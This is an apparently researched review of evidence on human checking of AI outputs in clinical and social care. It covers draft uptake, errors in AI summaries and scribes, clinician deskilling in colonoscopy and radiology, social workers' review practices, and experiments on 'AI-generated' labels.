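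In an interview with Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small warns that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. That may be true, but the study is not strong evidence of automation bias in the usual sense. The residents did not know which texts came from AI, so they could favour it only if they recognised its style. The AI drafts may have contained more errors initially, or their fluency may have made errors harder to spot. The attending physicians rated only the edited versions, so we cannot tell from their ratings which explanation is right.

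Some of the errors arose because the models could not process a whole record at once, a limit that no longer applies. The software worked from summaries of summaries instead and often muddled the order of events. The three-minute limit may also have inflated the number of errors that clinicians missed.

Review can work much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that doctors checking a transcript of their own dictation know what it should contain, while those checking an AI's summary may not.

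### Why clinicians reject most message drafts but miss errors in others

Figures from routine care seem to show the opposite. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When the system offered a draft, staff started from it only 19.4% of the time. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for those written from scratch, but the time staff spent reading, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out this saving.

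Other health systems had similar results. Hu and colleagues report uptake of 12% to 20% in several live pilots, although in one it rose to about 36% after nurses joined. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and almost always had to edit them.

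Physicians can rewrite drafts extensively. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft telling a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, and that no test results were available yet. The physician's reply was 59 words.

But clinicians reject and rewrite drafts for many reasons besides errors. In the NYU study, staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred a neutral tone, while support staff preferred a warmer one. A clinician can judge length and tone at a glance, but has to think about the patient to judge whether the advice is safe. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, says that changing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than writing a new message.

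The Dartmouth study also shows how much of the rewriting could be a matter of preference. Seegmiller and colleagues drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at one US health system. They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and estimated how much a clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the reply. They did not observe anyone editing a live draft. The best models would have reduced this editing by about 25%, and a reply from another clinician would have reduced it by 24%. If a colleague's reply needs about as much rewriting as the AI's, heavy rewriting is weak evidence that anyone has checked the facts.

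Clinicians can therefore use few AI drafts and still check those few poorly. Uptake is the share of all offered drafts that clinicians use, while the MedStar simulation measured what happened once physicians had a draft to edit. If a clinic received 1,000 drafts and used 200, 7% of those 200 contained a dangerous error, and clinicians missed two-thirds of the errors, about nine dangerous messages would reach patients. These rates come from different studies, and clinicians probably discard bad drafts more often than good ones, so the true number may well be lower.

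Uptake also depends on the task. TechTarget reports that physicians in a ten-week field study at Stanford used AI-generated hospital summaries in 57% of cases. A summary of a whole hospital stay takes much longer to write than a short message, so a draft saves more work. If that explains the difference in uptake, clinicians will rely most on AI for long documents, which are also the hardest to check.

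### How one error spreads through a record

An error that gets past the reviewer can mislead people who never saw the draft. Nolan (2025) describes a London case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. A healthy man in his mid-twenties had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, an AI tool called Annie, which helps GP practices process incoming documents, produced a summary that omitted the tonsillitis and instead stated that he had chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes. It also listed medications and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

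According to an NHS representative, the member of staff who reviewed the summary spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The man was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. The error was discovered when a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

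The reviewer had recognised the error, so this was not over-reliance, but it shows how much can depend on one person's review. Once the summary was in the record, it looked like any other entry, and whoever sent the invitation had no obvious reason to doubt it. An unnecessary screening appointment does little harm, but a doctor who relied on the same entry in an emergency could have treated the patient for heart disease.

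Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after people reported that AI scribes were causing errors in their records. It found that patients are often the ones who notice such mistakes. In a case described in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Patients are a weak safeguard, however, because many never read their records, and an NHS employee told Nolan that elderly or less literate patients might not know there was a problem.

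Errors can also pass from one AI system to another. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added AI-written notes to hospital records that predated language models, then had language models summarise the records. The added notes changed the content of the summaries. When a note tentatively suggested a diagnosis that the record did not support, the suggestion could carry over into the summary, and standard quality measures did not detect it. The experiment used notes generated for the study and did not simulate repeated rounds of note-writing, so it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

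Medical records had a similar problem before AI, because doctors often copy passages from old notes into new ones unedited. A reader can recognise a copied passage by its identical wording, but an AI summary rewords its source. If a note mentions possible heart failure and a later summary repeats it in different words, the next doctor may think two people reached the same conclusion independently. Correcting the original note will not necessarily correct the summary.

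## Do clinicians lose skill when they use AI regularly?

Some clinicians may become worse at working unaided after months of using AI, but the evidence comes from a few studies that disagree. In the best-known study, after clinics in Poland introduced AI, their experienced doctors found precancerous growths less often when working without it. Studies in Japan and Norway found no decline.

This loss of skill, called deskilling, would weaken human review, because a doctor who can no longer spot a small growth will not notice that the software missed it. The usual measures of reliance could also fail to show the problem. Relative self-reliance (RSR), for instance, leaves out cases that the person would have got wrong alone. Suppose the AI is wrong in ten cases that a clinician would get right alone, and the clinician keeps the right answer in six. RSR is 60%, and four patients get a wrong answer.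 If the clinician's skill declines so that they would get only five of the ten right alone, and they keep the right answer in three, RSR is still 60%, but seven patients get a wrong answer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

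In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

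Across 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running. That could explain how doctors get into the habit of waiting for the marker, but the Polish researchers did not track gaze in their own study.

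### Did the AI cause the fall?

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. One large change was that Poland's national colonoscopy screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

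The doctors may also have worked faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Without those data, nobody can tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were rushing through a longer list of patients.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt about whether the doctors lost skill. In the second period they found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, no better than the 28.4% they found before they had AI, although an earlier randomised trial found that this device raised detection by about a fifth. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection both with and without AI, so it fits these figures at least as well as a loss of unaided skill does.

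The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. Centres that started with high rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But all four centres declined, so regression to the mean explains the whole fall only if the first period was unusually good overall.

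The colonoscopy results fit skill loss better than one common criticism suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that genuine skill loss is hard to square with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas or advanced adenomas per colonoscopy. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, similar to the 21% fall in the detection rate. The study was too small to rule out chance on the first measure. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are generally larger and easier to see, so a decline in vigilance would probably show there last.

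In a letter published under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably, as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing more of the bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. That is a large exception for over-reliance, because a reviewer's own skill matters most in those cases.

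In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion*, whose literature search ran to August 2026, similarly describes the evidence for deskilling as a signal that may be affected by confounding.

### Studies that found no decline

The closest counterpart is a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which followed one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half the centre's examination rooms had detection software, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups were similar, and tracked detection over time with a running tally. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, while those who had started lower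 showed no significant change.

However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice alone, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software. The groups may also have been less alike than the matching suggests. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noticed that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers in the group without AI, and they suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. It attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between patients, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and AI would hardly have affected whether a doctor saw them. If so, any comparison between the groups is weaker, but the trend among patients examined without AI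 is less affected.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors in three successive phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
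|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a moderate decline, but not one as large as the central estimate from Poland. However, AI had not changed what these doctors found even while it was on, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill.

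Pedersen and colleagues also note that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software.

### Radiologists who stopped using AI

A study of lung scans fits that explanation. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used 980 chest CT scans that three senior radiologists had reported before they had any AI for such scans. The radiologists had recorded at least one lung nodule in 37.8% of the scans. After working with AI for about 26 months, they reread the same scans without it and reported nodules in 26.5%. After three months without AI, they read the scans again and reported nodules in 43.2%.

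The scans were identical, so a change in patients cannot explain the result. But the first reading was part of clinical work, with a patient waiting for the report, while the second was a research exercise based on the images alone. The second and third readings took place under the same conditions and make a fairer comparison, although the radiologists had already seen the scans by then. Nobody established which nodules were real, so some of the later increase could be false alarms.

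If the rebound is real, it looks more like a lapse in search habits than a loss of knowledge, because the radiologists recovered so quickly. The danger would then be greatest just after the software fails or a hospital switches it off. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less. The Norwegian researchers did not count polyps below that size, so they could have missed a similar effect.

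### Why AI can raise detection while skill falls

The largest recent trial favours AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received detection devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control facilities.

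This result does not contradict the Polish one. The Veterans Affairs study measured what patients gain when AI is available, while a study of deskilling has to measure what doctors can do without it. If a doctor's unaided rate dropped from 50% to 45%, but the same doctor reached 55% with the software on, the hospital's figures would show only an improvement. Dominitz and colleagues therefore say that the effect on skill remains undetermined.

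Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the Polish study, suspect that many trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. The same doctors treat both groups of patients in those trials, and exposure to AI may already have weakened their unaided work. In this design the control sites had no devices, so exposure could not have lowered their rate in that way.

There is also a little indirect evidence on skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, fear that doctors will look for AI markings instead of polyps and so miss growths that the software handles less well, such as serrated lesions. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the devices did not improve detection of serrated lesions after adjustment. Doctors who had stopped searching for themselves might be expected to find fewer of these lesions, but the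 main analysis found no association in either direction. A quarter of the 124 participating doctors surveyed worried about over-reliance.

An even larger analysis is less informative. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes more than 3 million colonoscopy records. Adenoma detection was higher in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019, and fewer cancers appeared between examinations. But much besides AI changed between those periods, and the comparison does not separately measure how clinicians perform without AI.

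### Trainees may never acquire the skill

Trainees who have always worked with AI may not develop the skills that experienced doctors could lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an existing skill, from never-skilling, in which AI replaces the mental work that would have built the skill, and mis-skilling, in which people adopt the software's errors. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier performance for comparison. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) quotes an editorial on the Veterans Affairs trial warning that a trainee's deficiency could stay hidden until the AI devices are removed.

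The Norwegian results for inexperienced doctors are ambiguous on this point. These doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment their unaided performance was no better at the end than at the start, about 17 months earlier. AI may have done them no harm, or they might have improved more without it. The study had no comparison group of learners who never used AI, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Also, three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

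He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether 336 medical students had AI during training in lung cancer diagnosis, during the later diagnostic task, or during both. Training with AI improved diagnostic performance, and students who had it at both stages were the most accurate. This is encouraging, but overall accuracy can't show whether the students missed fewer cancers or only raised fewer false alarms.

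For reasoning and written work, the best evidence comes from outside medicine and is less favourable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several experiments. High-school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better on maths practice problems, but worse than a group without AI once they had to work alone. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely prevented this harm. In another experiment, programmers given AI while learning an unfamiliar software library learned less about it. These participants were still acquiring a skill, so the results support concern about never-skilling more than the claim that experts forget what they know.

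Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, told The New York Times in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) that some medical schools had considered banning AI for the first years of training. The problem also affects experienced clinicians, who, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes, may still know little about a particular presentation. A consultant seeing a rare disease for the first time is a beginner at diagnosing it, and may already have an AI diagnosis on the screen.

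## What is known about social work and care?

British councils have adopted AI scribes quickly, and social workers have found false statements both in AI drafts and in finished records. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which can show how such errors arise but not how often. Social work also has little research comparable to the clinical experiments. Haider, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for Social Work England, the profession's regulator, in *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*. Of the peer-reviewed articles they included, 95% came from health disciplines.

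### How social workers use AI

The main attraction of AI assistants in social work is less paperwork. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a review by Research in Practice for the Department for Education, cites a British Association of Social Workers survey of 350 social workers. Respondents worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent on a computer or doing paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families.

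Magic Notes, the best-known AI scribe in the sector, drafts a case note, assessment or letter in the council's format after a visit or meeting. The social worker checks the draft and pastes it into the case management system. Some social workers never record the conversation but dictate their own account afterwards. This probably makes the draft easier to check, as it may for doctors who dictate their notes.

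The software also misses whatever nobody says aloud, such as a child's reaction to a parent or the state of the home. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025) describes a system in which social workers tag these moments during the visit. The tags appear in the transcript as reminders to add what the social workers saw.

Parker's *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025. Individual use is harder to estimate. In Rothera and Macdonald's survey of March 2025, 40% of social workers said they had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24% said they had used generative AI without such direction. Only 155 social workers answered, all of them volunteers, and focus groups suggested that some staff hide their use from employers. Dumfries and Galloway Council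 in Scotland trained 1,100 staff to use Magic Notes, but only about 300 use it regularly, according to its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, in the CELCIS webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The most detailed British study is *Scribe and Prejudice?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published in February 2026. The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most were with social workers who had used AI transcription tools. The researchers also spoke to senior managers who buy or evaluate the tools, and to experts from industry and academia.

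Most of the social workers said the tools saved time. In the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, reported savings ranging from an occasional two or three minutes to half the time a worker spent producing documents. Some workers could keep normal hours for the first time in years. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes, and neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful.

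Even the most enthusiastic users had seen errors. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The worker caught the error before it went into the case note. Another described a colleague who had not proofread a draft properly, which left wrong names or a conversation about somebody's cat on a child's file.

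Anyone who reads the note with the child in mind would notice a wrong name or a stray remark about a cat, so these errors suggest that someone barely read the draft. The invented suicidal thoughts are more worrying because they would look plausible in a case note. The reviewer has to remember the conversation well enough to know that the subject never came up.

The time social workers spent on checking varied as much as the time they saved. Some read for two minutes to rule out glaring errors. Others spent an hour, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with social care law. Bruff said that some people checked line by line and saved no time. Interviewees disagreed on what a proper check involves, and some felt they had too little training to benefit from the tools.

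### Why the interviews cannot give an error rate

None of the social workers said that AI errors had reached their own finished records, but several had seen such errors in colleagues' work. They would probably have said the same even if errors were common, because people can report only the mistakes they notice. The researchers also could not have estimated an error rate from 39 interviews.

Councils are better placed to measure errors, but Bruff said that their evaluations tend to focus on efficiency. A practice leader described one exception to Rothera and Macdonald, a check of 20 cases in which staff had used generative AI. The tool had saved time but sometimes missed critical information. The practice leader did not say in how many cases this happened, or whether the social workers had added the missing information before filing the record.

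It is also unclear how AI-assisted records compare with those social workers write themselves. Parker, an associate director at the Institute, accepts that tools used responsibly may produce records as good as or better than a stretched social worker's own notes. Another practice leader told Rothera and Macdonald that supervisors were approving reports with fewer revisions since the team began using AI. But fewer revisions do not prove the drafts were better, as with the lightly edited hospital summaries in New York.

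Some faults in an AI draft would be hard for a social worker to find even with careful reading. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports that when AI summarised case notes, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men than of women. Similar needs among women were more likely to be left out or described in milder terms. A social worker who knows the client might notice a missing need, but a slightly mild description of one woman does not look like an error, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many summaries. Accepting such a summary is therefore often not over-reliance in the strict sense, and telling staff to check harder would do little to correct the problem.

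### Why a wrong care record does particular harm

Social workers' records inform decisions about whether a child can stay with their parents, whether a disabled person is entitled to support, and whether an adult who cannot make their own decisions should live under constant supervision. These decisions often depend on what somebody said or what a social worker saw during a visit. No test can show whether a mother spoke of suicide last March, as a blood test can contradict a false diagnosis of diabetes. If her file wrongly records that she did, the next social worker may treat it as an established risk and repeat it in a report to a court.

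The mother may not know that the entry exists. People can ask for their records, but may never do so if they have no reason to suspect a mistake. Those who do ask may be adults who were in care as children and want to understand what happened to them. A false entry can give them a wrong account of their past or make it harder to seek redress.

AI drafts can need rewording even when the facts are right. Several social workers in the Institute's study found them too formal and academic, and one called a tool's way of referring to children "horrific". Correcting the wording takes time that workers could otherwise spend checking facts.

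Councils disagree about whether to allow AI in high-stakes work. CASCAIDr reports that some forbid AI transcription in statutory assessments (those the law requires), decisions about mental capacity, and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse or neglect). Others allow it if the worker reviews the output and the person concerned has consented. Dumfries and Galloway began its pilot in the team that protects adults at risk of harm, partly because the work was statutory and complex and partly because the team had many vacancies. Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week. The case for using AI there is strong because an overdue record can put someone in danger, but a team with many vacancies is likely to have little time to check the output.

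### Care homes and home care

Care providers use AI for some of the same tasks. Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) mentions transcription software that records assessments and creates care plans, and voice assistants that give reminders and advice. According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), four in five care providers in England now keep digital records. Digital records make AI drafting easier to add, though keeping them does not mean a provider uses AI.

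The available examples cover what the tools do and how they affect services, but include little about how well staff check them. Rothera and Macdonald mention a platform that uses predictions to help care home residents connect with their GP. After its introduction, GPs made 71% fewer visits to the home and residents made 36% fewer trips to A&E. Staff may have dealt with problems earlier, but the fall could also include omission errors, if the system raised no concern about residents who needed a doctor. The number of visits alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

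A care plan drafted by a chatbot carries a further risk, because the person who follows it may not have taken part in the assessment. If the draft leaves out a resident's difficulty in swallowing and the manager approves it, a new care worker on the night shift who has only the plan to go by may give the resident unsafe food. The manager's check is then the main protection, but evidence from care homes and home care does not yet show how reliable such checks are.

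### What carers think of human review

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested whether human review affects how fair an assessment seems. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed 1,102 responses. About half of these carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment. Each read about a social worker's home visit to assess Alex, a fictional person with mobility problems.

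The researchers randomly assigned the carers to one of three versions of the story. In the first, the social worker typed notes by hand. In the second, AI summarised a recording of the conversation, and the social worker checked the summary and corrected it where necessary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then rated nine aspects of the process. The table gives net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of them.

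| Statement about the process | Handwritten or typed notes | AI summary, reviewed | AI summary, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

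Carers rated the unreviewed summary significantly worse than the reviewed one on eight of the nine measures. On six measures, the reviewed summary did not differ significantly from manual notes. Even so, carers thought manual notes respected Alex's privacy better and treated Alex more as a person than the reviewed summary did.

The experiment shows that carers want a human to check the summary. It did not test whether a human check catches errors, because the carers read that the social worker had made any necessary corrections. Nobody rated a version in which a tired social worker skimmed the summary for two minutes, which is closer to some of the practice that the Institute's interviewees described. A council that promises human review may therefore gain more public trust than its checks justify.

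Some of the carers suggested a stronger safeguard in their written comments, which was to give the person assessed a copy of the summary and a chance to correct it. That would add a reviewer who was present at the conversation, but it would work less well for young children, people with advanced dementia, or anyone afraid of contradicting a social worker.

### What regulators and government say

Official reviews support human oversight but recognise that it takes time. Research in Practice found that AI moves some of a social worker's effort from entering information to checking it, so the net time saving is uncertain. It also doubts that any time saved will go to families, because social workers already work beyond their contracted hours.

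Councils face pressure to turn the time that AI saves into financial savings. One manager in the Institute's study wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reported in November 2026 that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 jobs that the county council was cutting. If a council plans its staffing around the time that AI saves without subtracting the time needed to check its output, the remaining staff will have to check less carefully or work longer.

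Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 86% of survey respondents who had graduated in the previous five years had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice. In the same survey, 70% of respondents worried that AI would weaken critical thinking, and only 38% of social workers felt confident that generative AI could complete the tasks they gave it.

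Rothera and Macdonald, who ran the survey, are too optimistic in considering this low confidence a good sign. They point to other research that has linked greater confidence in AI to less critical thinking, but a social worker can distrust a draft and still approve it at the end of a long day. Participants in their focus groups expected workload and tiredness to get in the way of careful editing.

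Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes the regulator's discussion at a summit in May 2026, where participants said that AI should play no role in decisions about someone's care. This is difficult to apply to AI scribes, because a tool that chooses which parts of an hour-long conversation go into an assessment influences the decision even if a human makes it. The participants disagreed about detailed guidance, which some thought might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own use of AI.

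The government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care in England on 20 November 2026. The guidance is mainly for councils, is not legally binding, and covers governance, accountability and professional oversight. News Anyway reports that the government promoted it with results from a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63%. The time to write up an assessment fell by about the same percentage, from 4 hours to 1.5. Meers and colleagues attribute an identical 63% saving to a trial in Sandwell, so it is not entirely clear where the figure comes from. The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30, which seems to conflict with the claim that AI gives social workers more time with people. None of these figures measures whether the records were accurate.

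Employers have devised their own checks. One told Rothera and Macdonald that its AI tool always leaves the analysis section of a home visit record blank, so the social worker has to write it. This keeps the worker thinking about the case, although they still have to check the facts in the other sections. Another team holds 15-minute sessions in which staff review AI-generated notes together and look for patterns in what the tool misses.

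Dumfries and Galloway requires staff to edit every note, but staff can edit a note without checking it, as the American physicians did when they changed drafts and left the errors in. Its line managers also make sure that records are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. A manager who was not at the meeting can judge a record's style much more easily than its accuracy. Removing the recognisable AI style also makes it harder for a later reader, such as a judge, to tell that AI drafted the text. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends instead that AI-generated care records be clearly identifiable.

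## Does an "AI-generated" label change how reviewers behave?

A label saying only that content is AI-generated often lowers people's opinion of the content, but there is little evidence that the label helps professionals find mistakes. In the closest clinical test, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they believed it came from AI or from a radiologist. In two smaller experiments, one on mammograms and one on computer code, reviewers corrected more errors when they knew the source. No published experiment seems to have tested whether labelling a drafted note, letter or care record leads staff to correct more of its errors.

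### Who reads the label

The value of a label depends on who reads it. A GP who approves an AI-drafted referral letter already knows where the draft came from, so a label can only be a reminder. The hospital consultant who receives the letter lacks that knowledge and, if it states that the patient has no allergies, may assume that the GP asked about them. A label would be a reason to ask again. A patient who gets a copy can use the label to decide how far to trust the letter or whether to query something in it.

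Asking readers what they think of labelled content is much easier, and much more common, than counting the errors they catch in it. But a doctor may rate a labelled letter as less reliable and still act on every word of it. To show that labels improve checking, a study has to include errors and compare how many of them readers catch with and without the label. It should also count the correct statements that readers reject, because a label that made staff distrust everything would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

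### Can clinicians recognise AI text without a label?

AI text is usually hard to recognise, so a label can tell the consultant something they might not otherwise know. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average do not reliably do better than chance at distinguishing AI content from human content. They did best with voices and worst with text.

Clinicians also have trouble telling AI-written text from human writing. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists judged whether a person or an AI had written research abstracts and were right 49.3% of the time. The study compares this with 44.7% among ear, nose and throat clinicians and 68% in an earlier study of biomedical abstracts. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) gave experienced clinicians five pairs of case reports on rare diseases, each with one published report and one from an AI system. Most identified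 the AI report in three pairs or fewer, though five pairs per person is a crude test.

Clinicians seem to rate a text lower when they suspect AI wrote it. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists to rate answers to readers' letters in a newspaper advice column. Experts had written half the answers and GPT-4 the other half. The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time. For scientific quality, they gave an average of 2.93 out of 5 to answers they thought AI had written and 3.75 to those they thought an expert had written. However, the answers GPT-4 had actually written scored slightly higher than the experts' answers.

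This may be prejudice against AI, or the clinicians may have disliked an answer first and then guessed that AI wrote it. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by randomly assigning the label each reader sees.

### The chest X-ray experiments

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the effect of labelling advice as AI-generated on 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often read X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a piece of diagnostic advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

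Radiologists rated the advice roughly half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians rated it about the same under either label. Yet radiologists still performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group.

Physicians differed widely in how they handled wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Because all the physicians received advice, we cannot tell how many of these mistakes came from over-reliance rather than ones they would have made anyway.

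The result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection to the Pakistani trial, that a plausible wrong answer can mislead doctors whatever its source. But it does not rule out a modest benefit from labels. Each physician had two cases with wrong advice, which produced about 530 diagnoses, or about 265 under each label if the groups were equal. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between the labels is more than eight percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five points, which would be well worth having.

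A follow-up study seems to contradict the first. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians similar materials with advice that was always correct. On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. Physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, with an odds ratio of 2.10 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59) for advice without arrows and only about 1.2 in the same statistical model for advice with arrows. With the AI label, average accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher for radiologists and 4.2 points higher for the other physicians, but neither difference was significant on its own.

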